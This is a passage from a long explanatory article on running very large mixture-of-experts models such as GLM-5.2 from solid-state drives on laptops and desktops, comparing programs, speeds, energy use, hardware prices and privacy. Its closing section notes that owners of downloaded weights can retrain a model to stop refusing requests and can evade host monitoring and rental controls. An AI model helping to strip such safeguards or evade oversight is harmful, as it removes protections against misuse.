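| 1.83 tok/s | fastest Strix Halo | 4.6 minutes | 1.5 hours | 52,700 |
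| 9.1 tok/s | six RTX 5090s | 55 seconds | 18 minutes | 262,000 |

Of these machines, only the six-GPU machine generates text as fast as most people read. Even there, a user who wants the model to reason at length waits many minutes before the answer begins. Tom's Hardware puts the minimum speed for live use at 20 to 30 tokens per second, and no GLM-5.2 result in Colibrì reaches it.

The laptop can write a short answer or two overnight if the user turns reasoning off. The commenter egberts1 said the Dell server, which runs at a similar speed, was good for an overnight job. Another commenter couldn't think of any use for so little text, about 3,900 tokens in twelve hours.

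At 1 token per second, the model could reason through two difficult questions overnight, at 10,000 tokens each, and still have time to write up the answers. It could instead summarise a batch of documents without reasoning. If a document has 500 tokens and its summary 135, reading takes about two minutes with a 3 GB/s drive, provided that calculation keeps up with the drive, and writing takes a little over two more. That allows around 110 summaries in eight hours. Sleeping Robots suggests such summaries and overnight code reviews as the practical uses.

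A coding agent's work is harder to fit in. The 43,000 tokens that GLM-5.2 used per task in Artificial Analysis's tests would take twelve hours, and an agent also needs time to read files and command output. If it misunderstands the task in the first few minutes, the user may not find out until morning. codazoda, another commenter on vforno's announcement, proposed replacing the chat window with a ticket system, in which the user files requests and returns when the work is done.

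Tabbit quotes a Reddit user who had run a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 around the clock for a month to search for bugs. Each round took about three and a half days and produced 10 to 15 new bug reports, one or two of which were false. The quotation doesn't include the model's speed or the program used to run it. At 1 token per second, the model would generate about 300,000 tokens per round.

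## Other programs that run models larger than memory

Colibrì combined methods that researchers and hobbyists had been developing since 2023. By the spring of 2026, several programs could read a large model's experts from a drive, and one of them ran GLM-5.2 just over two weeks before vforno announced Colibrì.

### Where the idea came from

*DeepInfer-Mac* (Li, 2026) traces the approach to FlexGen, a 2023 research system that split a model across graphics memory, main memory and disk. FlexGen processed large batches so that many requests shared each read, but this helps little when one person is waiting for one answer. In the same year, llama.cpp adopted memory-mapped files, which let it run models larger than memory.

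Apple's paper *LLM in a flash*, from December 2023, dealt with dense models. In some of these, most units in a layer output zero for any given token, so a program can leave their weights on the drive. Apple's method predicted which units would matter, kept in memory the weights used for the last few tokens, and stored related weights side by side so that each read fetched a larger block. As quoted in *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* (2026), Apple reported running models up to twice the size of memory, 4 to 5 times as fast as with simple loading on a processor and 20 to 25 times as fast on a graphics card.

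A mixture of experts makes this much easier, because the router identifies exactly which weights a token needs, and those weights come in blocks of many megabytes. Also in December 2023, Eliseev and Mazur published their program for Mixtral, which kept the experts in main memory and copied them to a graphics card as needed. It cached recently used experts and guessed the next layer's experts by running that layer's router early. Colibrì uses both methods, with a drive in place of main memory.

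### Large models on Macs in March 2026

Dan Woods was the first of the 2026 hobbyists to attract wide attention. His program, flash-moe, ran Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-397B on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. FlashMoE, the KAIST research system with the trained cache rule, is unrelated. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Woods gave Apple's paper to the AI coding agent Claude Code and had it run 90 experiments to find the fastest design.

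The first version stored the experts in 2 bits and generated more than 5.5 tokens per second. Claude, which wrote most of the accompanying paper, called the output indistinguishable from a 4-bit version's, but Willison thought the description of the tests lacked detail. The 2-bit model turned out to write backslashes where JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, requires quotation marks. That made it unreliable at calling tools, so Woods switched to 4 bits, which reduced the speed to 4.36 tokens per second.

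flash-moe also changes the model in another way. Qwen3.5-397B normally uses ten experts per layer, and flash-moe runs only four. fiveangle, in *Flashchat*, a modified copy of the project, lists 60 layers and 6.75 MB per expert, so a token needs 1.6 GB of experts instead of 4.1 GB. With all ten, reading would take two and a half times as long, and the speed would probably fall to about 2 tokens per second.

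fiveangle's list of failed experiments is useful to anyone building a similar program. Compressing the experts on the drive made generation 13 per cent slower, because decompression took longer than the smaller reads saved. Guessing experts from the previous token was right only 25 per cent of the time and cost 18 per cent of the speed. Running the router early cost 38 per cent.

Others soon tried larger models and smaller machines. On 24 March, Willison (2026) reported that one user was running Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on a Mac with 96 GB of memory. He gave no speed, but another user reached about 1.7 tokens per second with 128 GB. The developer anemll ran Qwen3.5-397B on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, several times as fast as Colibrì later ran GLM-5.2 on the July laptop.

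### What was left for Colibrì to add

Borio had GLM-5.2 running on a 64 GB Mac by 23 June, a week after Z.ai published the weights. He used a modified copy of DwarfStar (ds4), an engine by the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who publishes as antirez. DwarfStar is deliberately narrow, according to its documentation. It was first designed to run DeepSeek V4 Flash on Macs with at least 96 GB of memory, and it reads experts from the drive on machines with less memory.

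Borio's runs used about 32 GB of memory and generated 2.5 tokens per second when producing 8 tokens and 2.0 when producing 64. These were warm runs, so a cold start would be slower. Like Colibrì, his program recorded which experts the model used and kept the frequently used ones in memory.

Running a model of this size on very little memory wasn't new either. *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine* described doing it in May with ordinary llama.cpp and a 1-bit file. Under vforno's announcement, Roxxik described a similar prototype for an earlier Kimi model, and Cieric was working on one at the time. When someone asked whether ds4 had inspired Colibrì, vforno praised antirez but didn't clearly answer.

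Colibrì may well have been the first program to run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with all eight experts per layer, in about 25 GB of memory and without using a graphics card. It was easy to try because the engine was one C file that needed no other libraries. These are achievements of engineering and packaging, since the basic method was already public and people were already using it on models of this size.

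### Different ways to divide the bits

giannisan runs GLM-5.2 with another modified copy of ds4, on a PC with 30 GB of main memory and a 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti graphics card. It generates about 0.40 tokens per second. antirez made the 211 GB model file, but the speed belongs to giannisan's version of the program.

The file stores the experts in about 2 bits per weight and nearly everything else in 8. giannisan points out that the program loads the always-used weights once but reads experts from the drive repeatedly. Storing the experts in fewer bits therefore saves time on every token, while doing the same for the other weights saves only memory. The always-used weights take up 21 GB in this file, compared with 9.9 GB in Colibrì's first file. On a laptop with 25 GB of memory and no graphics card, they would leave almost no room for anything else.

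anemll, in *GLM-5.2-sidecar*, goes further and stores the experts in a 1-bit format. The program for it, a modified llama.cpp, keeps a fixed number of places in memory for experts and fills them from the drive. The example command asks for 64 places. If that means 64 per layer, they take up about 53 GB, far too much for a small laptop. anemll gives no speed, so this version can't be ranked against the others.

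The largest model in this group is Kimi K3. A post on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* introduces WASTE, an engine from SQLite Cloud that runs the model on a 64 GB MacBook Pro at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second. WASTE needs at least 29 GB of memory. It stores experts at 3 bits per weight and reads about 17 GB of them per token from a drive that delivers 12.8 GB per second.

WASTE's 3-bit format compresses weights in groups of eight instead of rounding each one separately. It replaces each group with the sum of three patterns, one from each of three lists of 256. Identifying each pattern takes 8 bits, so eight weights take 24 bits. The average error in the expert weights is 19.4 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for a 4-bit version. The developers judged that the 4-bit version's small gain in accuracy didn't justify reading a third more data for each token.

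### DeepInfer-Mac: a research paper on the same problem

Li's DeepInfer-Mac, from October 2026, is the closest research counterpart to Colibrì. It runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model almost the same size as GLM-5.2, on an M4 MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The paper documents its tests in detail, so it shows more clearly than most user reports what such a small machine can do.

The model has 748 billion parameters, but 197 billion of them are in Engram, a set of lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. Each token needs only a few rows of those tables. The other parameters form a mixture of experts with 40 layers. Each layer has 384 experts, and a token uses six of them. Across all layers, a token uses 240 experts, or about 3.5 GB, which is less than a third of what GLM-5.2 needs at 4 bits.

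Li ran individual layers to see where rounding did the most damage, then stored most experts at 2 or 3 bits per weight. The whole file takes up 362 GB on the drive. About 8 GB of always-used weights stay in memory, with another 4.8 GB reserved for experts in the tests.

When the router picks an expert that isn't in memory, DeepInfer-Mac reads it straight into a buffer that the graphics unit can use without further copying. The graphics unit runs its tasks with a delay, so it may still be using an expert after the program has moved on. Overwriting that expert too early would corrupt the result. DeepInfer-Mac therefore locks each buffer until the calculation has finished, and starts optional reads only if enough buffers remain for the next layer.

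Li first measured complete requests, each starting with an empty expert cache:

| Request | Prompt tokens | Wait for first token | Tokens per second after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| English explanation | 22 | 65 s | 0.21 |
| Python function | 27 | 27 s | 0.25 |
| Chinese explanation | 25 | 28 s | 0.72 |
| Find a code in a text | 971 | 145 s | – |
| Find a code in a longer text | 3,764 | 309 s | – |

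The model found the code both times. The program's memory use peaked at 18 GB, but other applications were open, and the Mac's swap use rose from 7 to 14 GB during the tests. Li warns against reading the table as a comparison of languages, because the machine's condition changed between requests and the first request included some startup work.

A second test compared three ways of scheduling the reads. Each had to produce the same tokens from the same starting point, with a warm cache.

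| Schedule | Tokens per second | Data read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Read, then compute | 0.77 | 2.17 GB |
| Compute cached experts during the reads | 0.92 | 2.16 GB |
| Also guess the next layer's experts | 1.11 | 2.28 GB |

The cache held about 2 per cent of the experts but avoided almost 40 per cent of the reading. This supports the expectation that even a small cache helps because neighbouring tokens share experts.

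Guessing made generation 21 per cent faster than overlap alone and was faster in all nine parts of the test, though it required 5 per cent more reading. The benefit of overlap alone is less certain. It made generation 19 per cent faster overall than no overlap, but in the median part it reduced the time by only 3 per cent, so a few parts must account for most of the gain.

flash-moe became slower when it tried to guess ahead. The cause may be in how the two programs handled their guesses. fiveangle attributes the slowdown to overhead and to wrong guesses that pushed useful experts out of the cache. DeepInfer-Mac reads the experts it needs first and makes guessed ones the first candidates for removal. The machines also differ, so Li's result doesn't show that guessing would help on every Mac, or on a laptop with a 1 GB/s drive.

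The paper includes little about answer quality. The program passed 78 tests, many of which compared miniature versions of the model with DeepSeek's code. In an older check, the converted model's top choice matched the next token from DeepSeek's online service in 123 of 141 cases. The service was running an earlier release of the model, so the mismatches can't all be attributed to rounding.

### Keeping the experts in main memory

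Some systems don't read from the drive once the model has loaded. They keep all the experts in main memory and copies of as many as possible on the graphics card. To use any other expert, the program can either copy it to the card or run it on the processor from main memory.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeToken*, do some of each. Copying and processor work both draw on the same main memory, so FreeToken divides the missing experts in a way that lets both finish together:

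experts to copy = missing experts × speed of the link to the card ÷ speed of main memory

Suppose four experts are missing from the card and the link to it is a quarter as fast as main memory. The program copies one expert to the card, using a quarter of the memory's bandwidth, while the processor runs the other three with the rest. The copied expert stays on the card and may be used again for the next token.

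FreeToken runs the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 22 to 25 tokens per second on an RTX 5090. That model needs about 3.5 GB of experts per token, almost exactly as much as the model in DeepInfer-Mac, so fast memory and a powerful graphics card make generation 30 to 120 times as fast as on the MacBook Air. FreeToken also runs GLM-5.2 on one workstation graphics card at twice the speed of llama.cpp.

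*OSTINATO* (Guo, 2026) focuses on coding agents, which repeatedly run a tool and then read a few hundred tokens of its output. Processing even this short text requires more than half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's experts, and llama.cpp's expert cache copies 76.5 GB to the graphics cards each time. Guo calculated that copying an expert is worthwhile only if at least about 11 tokens need it, but typically only three to six tokens needed each expert missing from the cards. Ostinato leaves those missing experts in main memory, where the processor runs them, and runs the others on the cards.

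With four RTX 4090D cards, this cut the typical wait after a tool call to 0.8 seconds, from 2.4 to 3.4 seconds. Whole sessions finished 1.36 to 3.83 times as fast as with other engines at their default settings. When Guo adjusted the other engines to match, the speedup fell to between 1.30 and 1.94 times, so some of the original gain came from the other engines' poor defaults.

Ostinato's results also suggest that GLM models may benefit less from keeping popular experts in fast memory. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cards held about half the experts and handled 85 per cent of requests. With GLM-5.3-Flash, they held 39 per cent of the experts and handled only 50 per cent of requests.

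Intel's Optane memory fitted into a server's memory slots and was slower than ordinary RAM but much faster than flash. One machine with Optane reportedly ran Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens per second. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, so at 4 bits per parameter this speed requires reading about 64 GB of weights per second, far more than any single solid-state drive can supply. Intel has discontinued Optane, which a commenter on vforno's announcement regretted.

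### Which comparisons are fair

The table covers the programs that read experts from a drive and, for contrast, one llama.cpp machine that holds the whole model in memory. That machine, described in the Hacker News discussion *GLM-5.2 – How to Run Locally*, has 512 GB of RAM and two RTX 3090 cards. The bit counts apply only to the experts. Data per token is the amount of expert data a token uses, whether it comes from the drive or a cache, and some of these figures are calculated from file sizes.

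| Program and model | Bits | Memory | Drive | Expert data per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colibrì, GLM-5.2 | 4 | 25 GB | 1 GB/s | 11.3 GB | 0.05–0.1 |
| Colibrì, GLM-5.2 (Sleeping Robots) | 4 | 128 GB | 3 GB/s | 6.3 GB, some experts skipped | 0.42 |
| llama.cpp, GLM-5.1 | under 2 | 16 GB | 0.65 GB/s | – | 0.05 |
| ds4 copy, GLM-5.2 (giannisan) | 2 | 30 GB + 16 GB card | PCIe 4.0 | 5.9 GB | 0.40 |
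| ds4 copy, GLM-5.2 (Borio) | 2.6 | 64 GB | warm runs | 7 GB | 2.0–2.5 |
| flash-moe, Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 48 GB | 17.5 GB/s | 1.6 GB | 4.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 on an M4 Max | – | 128 GB | – | – | 1.7 |
| DeepInfer-Mac, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2–4 | 24 GB | – | 3.5 GB | 0.21–0.72 |
| WASTE, Kimi K3 | 3 | 64 GB | 12.8 GB/s | 17 GB | 0.32–0.34 |
| llama.cpp, GLM-5.2 | 4 | 512 GB + two cards | not needed | 11 GB | about 6 |

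Most pairs of rows are weak evidence of which program is better. One commenter compared flash-moe's 5 tokens per second with Colibrì's 1 on a newer Mac and saw plenty of room for improvement in Colibrì. But GLM-5.2 needs seven times as much expert data per token as flash-moe's cut-down Qwen. Flash-moe's drive was also more than seventeen times as fast as the July laptop's.

The Colibrì result most comparable to giannisan's is about 0.65 tokens per second with a 202 GB version of GLM-5.2. The files are nearly the same size and both machines have a graphics card, but Colibrì's machine has twice the main memory, a larger card and a second drive. These could easily explain the whole difference in speed.

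Colibrì takes 9.4 seconds per token with Kimi K3, and WASTE takes about 3. Colibrì's file has more bits per weight, and its drive was half as fast. Adjusting WASTE's time for both differences gives around 6 seconds. WASTE may be more efficient, but the remaining gap could also come from the processor or the amount of memory.

Tests that change one thing on one machine are much more informative. Li's comparison of schedules is one example. In another, WASTE's developers moved the model from the Mac's internal drive to a USB enclosure that read at 0.94 GB per second, and the time per token rose from about 3 seconds to 13.

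### Is Colibrì faster than llama.cpp?

When Colibrì launched, the commenter ac29 asked whether it would "actually bring more performance" than llama.cpp. vforno answered many other comments but not this one, and no one seems to have published a controlled comparison of the two programs since.

Colibrì may be faster than llama.cpp when most experts have to be read from the drive, because it uses explicit reads, which were faster than memory mapping in both Roxxik's and flash-moe's tests. This evidence is indirect, since both tests involved other programs. Colibrì's calculations may also be slower than llama.cpp's, which would cancel some of the gain.

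The one llama.cpp result on a comparably small machine is of limited use for comparison with Colibrì. The PC with 16 GB took 22.7 seconds per token, slightly longer than the July laptop's 10 to 20, with a slower drive and a much smaller model file. Its user set aside 4 GB for the graphics unit, leaving 12 GB for everything else. The always-used weights in anemll's similar 1-bit file take up 15.5 GB. If GLM-5.1's are about the same size, llama.cpp had to reread some of them from the drive for every token, which Colibrì avoids on a 25 GB machine.

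A fair test would be simple to run, because both Colibrì and llama.cpp can load GGUF files. It would use the same file, prompt and memory limit on one computer, with Colibrì's expert skipping and drafting turned off, and would measure cold and warm runs separately. Testers should also record the version of llama.cpp, which now has an expert cache for graphics cards. If the whole model fits in memory, Colibrì's way of reading the drive no longer matters, and llama.cpp could easily be faster.

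### Flash memory as fast as graphics memory

All these programs have to cope with flash storage being much slower than memory. High-bandwidth flash is a proposed technology that would close most of that gap by stacking many flash chips and reading from them in parallel. The stack would sit next to the graphics processor instead of across a slow connection. *Beyond Capacity* (Kim, Jin and Kim, 2026) cites a capacity of 512 GB and a read speed of 1.6 TB per second for one stack.

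A single stack could hold the current 429 GB version of GLM-5.2. The experts for one token take up 11.3 GB at 4 bits, and the stack could deliver them in about 7 milliseconds, compared with almost 4 seconds for a 3 GB/s drive. Reading the always-used weights from the same stack would bring the total to about 13 milliseconds per token, or 75 tokens per second, not counting calculation time.

Flash would still have a delay of 1 to 30 microseconds before each read. This hardly matters on today's drives because the read itself takes so much longer. But such a stack would read a layer's eight experts in about 94 microseconds, so a 30-microsecond delay would add almost a third. The design in *Beyond Capacity* therefore selects experts early and starts reading them before the normal routing step, much as Colibrì guesses the next layer's experts. The design also keeps frequently changing data in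 ordinary fast memory because flash is slow to write and wears out.

In simulations with five models, this design handled 1.9 times as many tokens per second as one that sends all the flash data through the neighbouring memory. Both designs have high-bandwidth flash, so the figure doesn't show how much faster this design would be than a present-day computer. The paper gives no price for the flash, and a stack that costs as much as several graphics cards would be of little use to the people who now run Colibrì on laptops.

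## Energy, cost and privacy compared with a hosted service

People can also use GLM-5.2 through a company that runs it on its own servers. When Z.ai released the model, it charged $4.40 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer cost about a fifth of a cent. On the July laptop, the electricity alone for such an answer would probably cost about four times as much.

### How much energy it takes to read from flash

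A computer uses far more energy to read a bit from flash than from memory. Kyung, Yun and Ahn (2025), in *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency*, worked out what this means for mixture-of-experts models. They simulated servers with Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, which have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to the chip. Reading one bit from HBM takes 4.2 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. If the bit is on a drive, the server needs three steps:

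- read it from flash: 102.4 picojoules
- write it to HBM: 4.2 picojoules
- read it from HBM for the calculation: 4.2 picojoules

The total is 110.8 picojoules, about 26 times as much. The simulation adds the energy for calculations and the power that graphics processors and memory draw when idle. It then compares three places to keep the routed experts, with all other weights in HBM.

For Mixtral, a token took 3.8 to 12.5 times as much energy with the experts on the drive as with everything in HBM. For DeepSeek-R1, which like GLM-5.2 has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight per token, it took 4.7 to 9.8 times as much. Keeping the experts on the drive took 2.1 to 3.6 times as much energy as keeping them in main memory. The ratios stay well below 26 because attention, calculation and idling use energy wherever the experts are stored.

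The ranges reflect how many requests the server handles together. In a large batch, many tokens share each expert the server reads. Even with 1,024 requests at once, reading from the drives used 80 per cent of the total energy for DeepSeek-R1.

In the simulation, prefetching, which starts reading experts before the model needs them, removed most of the slowdown. With a fast enough connection, DeepSeek-R1 took as little as 1.25 times as long per token as it did with everything in HBM. But prefetching doesn't reduce energy use, because the server still reads the same data from flash. Wrong guesses about which experts are needed would increase energy use by adding unnecessary reads.

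Flash that uses less energy per bit could change the result. Kyung and colleagues compared Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model stored on a drive, with Llama 3.3, a dense 70-billion-parameter model held in HBM. Maverick used less energy per token when the server handled one or two requests at a time and flash energy fell to about 10 picojoules per bit, a tenth of today's figure. They suggest that phones could benefit most, since a phone usually serves one person.

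GLM-5.2 would benefit less than Llama 4 Maverick because it reads 22.6 billion weights from the drive for each token, compared with about 3 billion for Maverick.

The setting also differs from a home computer in several ways. The simulated servers stored each weight in 16 bits, while Colibrì uses 4. Their routers chose experts evenly, which real routers don't do. Most importantly, the servers were fast, so they spent little time waiting on each token. A laptop running Colibrì takes many seconds per token and draws power the whole time.

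### An estimate for the July laptop

No one seems to have published a measurement of the power a computer draws while running Colibrì, although a commenter on vforno's announcement asked for one. Suppose the July laptop draws 30 watts and generates 0.07 tokens per second, in the middle of its reported range:

- 30 watts ÷ 0.07 tokens per second ≈ 430 joules per token
- 430 joules × 1 million tokens ≈ 119 kilowatt-hours (kWh)
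- 1 million tokens ÷ 0.07 tokens per second ≈ 165 days

At the study's rate, reading 11.3 GB from flash uses about 9 of the 430 joules. Nearly all the rest keeps the laptop running for 14 seconds. The study's main warning and its point about prefetching therefore hardly apply here. On the laptop, shortening the wait saves energy unless it raises the power by at least the same factor.

The table extends the estimate to faster machines. All the wattages are assumptions, as is the electricity price of $0.15 per kWh.

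| Machine | Assumed power | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Time for a million tokens | Electricity for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July laptop | 30 W | 0.07 | 430 J | 165 days | $17.90 |
| 128 GB desktop | 100 W | 1 | 100 J | 12 days | $4.20 |
| llama.cpp machine with 512 GB | 500 W | 6 | 83 J | 2 days | $3.50 |
| Six RTX 5090s | 1,500 W | 9.1 | 165 J | 31 hours | $6.90 |

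The laptop would match the hosted price of $4.40 per million tokens only if electricity cost less than 4 cents per kWh. One commenter on vforno's announcement pays 7 to 9 cents, which is cheap, but even at that rate the same number of tokens would cost about $9.50. If the laptop would be on anyway, only the extra power counts, but this is unlikely to reduce the cost by three quarters.

At 1 token per second, the electricity alone costs about as much as the hosted service. That is still a poor deal, because the hosted service is far faster and its price also covers the servers, the staff and usually a profit.

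OpenRouter passes requests on to hosting companies, and its *Z.ai* listed 24 of them for GLM-5.2 in mid-November 2026. The most common price was still $4.40 per million output tokens, the same as in June. Other prices ranged from $0.59, after an 87 per cent discount, to $8.00. Speeds ranged from 18 to 183 tokens per second. The hosts with the highest output prices charged very little for input, which suits coding agents because they read much more than they write.

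These prices also suggest a limit on the hosts' energy use. One host charged $2.00 without a discount. If it paid 8 cents per kWh and spent the whole price on electricity, with nothing left for hardware, it could buy 90 joules per token. Unless it sells at a loss or subsidizes output with income from input, it must use much less than the laptop's 430 joules per token.

For jobs that can wait overnight, the right comparison is a batch service, which returns results within a day at a lower price. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists a batch price of $2.20 per million output tokens for the newer GLM-5.3. A computer running at 1 token per second writes 28,800 tokens in eight hours, which would cost about 6 cents at that price.

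Reading long prompts is the only job for which the laptop's electricity may cost less than a hosted service. For a 500-token prompt, reading from the drive takes about six minutes and uses 22 joules per token. At that rate, a million prompt tokens would use about 6 kWh, or $0.90, not counting any extra time for calculation. Hosted services usually charge $1.40 for the same input, but some charge much less, and the laptop would need more than a week to finish. If electricity is the main concern, Colibrì is best used in the mode that reads a document and picks one of a few allowed answers.

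### What the hardware costs in late 2026

A computer bought for this purpose can't pay for itself. The July laptop would generate 2.2 million tokens if it ran nonstop for a year, and a host charges less than $10 for that many. A machine that generates 1 token per second would produce $139 worth in the same time.

High memory prices make it more attractive to keep experts on a drive. Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026) put the cheapest 32 GB kit of fast DDR5 at $430 in late November, compared with $100 to $200 in October 2025. That is over $13 per gigabyte. In *The SSD crisis is being defeated*, Roach (2026) found 1 TB and 2 TB drives for less than $0.15 per gigabyte on 24 November. At these prices, space for the 429 GB GLM-5.2 file would cost about $5,800 in memory and $64 on a drive.

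Memory may not get cheaper soon. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, from 11 November, reports that memory makers' revenue rose 369 per cent in a year while shipments rose about 4 per cent, so customers paid much more for almost the same amount of memory.

The table compares the main options. Server prices are from July 2026, and speeds for the first two rows come from Colibrì users.

| Option | Price | Tokens per second |
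|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on a laptop you already own | nothing, or $140 for a drive | 0.05–0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 on a 128 GB desktop | about $4,000 | 0.4–1.8 |
| GLM-5.2 on a used server with 768 GB | $5,800, perhaps much more | perhaps 6 |
| GLM-5.2 on a rented server with 768 GB | $12 an hour or €2,300 a month | depends on the server |
| A smaller model on a 32 GB computer | nothing, or $430 for memory | 6–10 for Qwen3.6 |
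| Hosted GLM-5.2 | $4.40 per million output tokens | 18–183 |

**An existing laptop** costs nothing extra if it has 429 GB of free space. Otherwise, it needs more storage. TechRadar's *SSD prices are soaring* lists 1 TB drives at $140 to $248 in the Black Friday sales. The cheapest reads up to 6 GB per second, six times as fast as the July laptop's virtual drive. If it kept up that speed, reading a cold token's experts would take about 2 seconds instead of 11.

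**A 128 GB desktop** is expensive mainly because of its memory. Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026) found 64 GB of DDR5 for $915 in October, so two kits would cost about $1,830. A single 128 GB kit can cost $3,399, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. Complete computers have risen less in price than memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026), so they are often better value. Nvidia's DGX Spark, for example, has 128 GB and costs $3,999. The speeds in the table come from similar AMD machines.

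**A used server** can hold the entire 4-bit model in memory. In the comments on vforno's announcement, walrus01 pointed to a Dell server with 768 GB of memory for $5,799. Its memory delivers 282 GB per second by adrian_b's estimate, which would allow at most 12 or 13 tokens per second. The llama.cpp machine with 512 GB reaches about 6 tokens per second.

Other commenters doubted the price. One said a terabyte of memory alone now costs twice walrus01's budget of $10,000, and another valued 768 GB in a current server at €20,000. The Dell uses an older type of memory, which may explain some of the difference. Such servers are also very loud, and walrus01 advised keeping one in a garage or laundry room.

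**A rented server** suits short bursts of work. walrus01 calculated that an Amazon server with 768 GB of memory costs about $12 an hour, or more than $8,900 a month. The German company Hetzner rents out a server with the same amount of memory and a large graphics card for €2,300 a month. If the Amazon server generated 6 tokens per second for a single user, a million tokens would cost about $560, over a hundred times the hosted price. Serving many conversations at once could lower the cost per token, but few individuals have that much work.

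**A smaller model** is the only way to get a comfortable speed from an ordinary computer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, which needs 17 to 20 GB of memory, scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index in April 2026 rankings cited by Engadget, while the best hosted models scored 57. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. If the two versions of the index are comparable, choosing a smaller model means a real loss of ability.

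The loss may disappear if GLM-5.2 runs so slowly that the user has to turn off its reasoning. OpenRouter lists GLM-5.2's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond as 89.5 per cent with full reasoning and 68.6 per cent without. Epoch AI, a research group, lists 71 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 that reasons before answering. At 6 tokens per second, a small model can write 10,000 tokens of reasoning in under half an hour. On the July laptop, GLM-5.2 needs about two hours to write a 500-token answer without reasoning. One set of science questions can't show which model gives better answers in general, but these results make GLM-5.2 on a slow laptop a doubtful choice for hard questions.

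### Reasons to keep the model at home

Cost matters less to people who can't send their work to another company. This may include a lawyer with client files or a hospital with patient records that no outsider is allowed to see. A hosted service receives the text of every request, and customers can't easily check that it deletes the text as promised. With Colibrì, the text never leaves the computer, and the model works without an internet connection. These users may have no other way to get an answer from a model of this size, even if it takes all night.

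A local copy also protects against losing access. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June after the US government had restricted the model to US citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Anyone who had built their work around that model had to find another. noze (2026) uses the case to argue that AI is too important to exist only as a service that someone else can switch off. noze has an interest in this argument because it sells AI systems that run on customers' own machines.

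Hosts can also change what they serve without telling customers. *How far behind are open models?* notes that bugs in a host's setup can make an open model perform slightly worse, and that this is hard to detect. Weights stored on a researcher's own drive stay the same, so the researcher can use them to repeat an experiment years later.

Research into the model may be the strongest reason to run it locally. A hosted service returns text and sometimes a few probabilities. With the weights and the program on the same computer, a researcher can record which experts each token uses, read the numbers that pass between layers, or switch off an expert and see what changes. Colibrì's expert atlas is a simple example. Much of this work doesn't need long answers, so it suits a slow machine better. Even so, running a thousand 500-token prompts one after another would take the July laptop more than four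 days.

### Private servers and smaller models

For most people with these needs, renting a private server is more practical. The customer controls the software on it, and the rental company doesn't normally look at what the server processes. Under vforno's announcement, swiftcoder asked why a law firm or a research lab would need a computer on its own premises instead. monegator doubted that Europeans could trust any American company's promise of confidentiality. swiftcoder accepted that the US government can secretly demand data from American hosts, but answered that Europeans could rent from a European company.

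Hosted services also offer some protection at a much lower price. OpenRouter can restrict business customers' GLM-5.2 requests to hosts in Europe. In November, two companies offered this at $4.40 and $4.84 per million output tokens, and a request fails if neither is available. Some hosts also promise not to keep any data. *How far behind are open models?* reports that several groups that test AI models use such hosts for secret test questions, even though a leak would ruin their tests. These arrangements require trusting a host with the data, so they don't help someone whose rules forbid sharing it at all.

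Open weights provide most of the independence of running the model at home. If one of the 24 hosts stops offering GLM-5.2, a customer can move to another the same day. A cautious user could also keep the 429 GB file on a $140 drive and, if every host stopped offering the model, rent a server to run it. This is almost as safe as running the model at home and much faster, as long as someone still rents out servers.

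A smaller local model gives the same privacy as Colibrì with GLM-5.2 and also works offline. It is good enough for many confidential jobs, such as summarising letters or sorting documents. Newer models may further narrow the gap in quality with GLM-5.2. Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes the model of that name, which has 320 billion parameters, as better than GLM-5.2 at coding and general tasks. Colibrì runs a compressed copy of it at more than 5 tokens per second on the Intel desktop.

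Running GLM-5.2 on a slow computer is therefore the best option only for a fairly small group of people who need a large model, can't let their data leave the building, can't afford a machine with enough memory, and either have only a few questions or can wait days for answers.

### Who controls a downloaded model

The privacy that protects a lawyer also protects someone who wants to do harm. A hosting company can look for dangerous requests, refuse them, close an account or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this with a copy on a private computer. The owner can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and walrus01 mentioned people who run models altered in this way.

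This follows from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights and would be true even without Colibrì. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's description of the GLM-5.2 licence as having "no regional limits". Once people have downloaded the files, Z.ai can't recall them, even if it later finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, working with security teams in China, found 2,436 security flaws in 269 software projects. In ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it completed 130 tasks with a six-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. These abilities can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

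Colibrì adds little to what an attacker can already do. A hosted model writing 50 tokens per second can produce about a million tokens in six hours. The July laptop would need around six months to produce as many, and a machine running at 1 token per second would need more than twelve days. An attacker with a few hundred dollars could instead rent a large server for a day and run the published weights there, without any host reading the requests.

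A server rental company, however, has its customers' payment details, can answer questions from the police and can shut a server down. Governments could also require it to check its customers. Running a model on a laptop at home avoids all of this, so Colibrì could help someone who badly wants to stay hidden and is willing to wait a long time for output. If similar programs become much faster, controls on rented hardware will be less effective.

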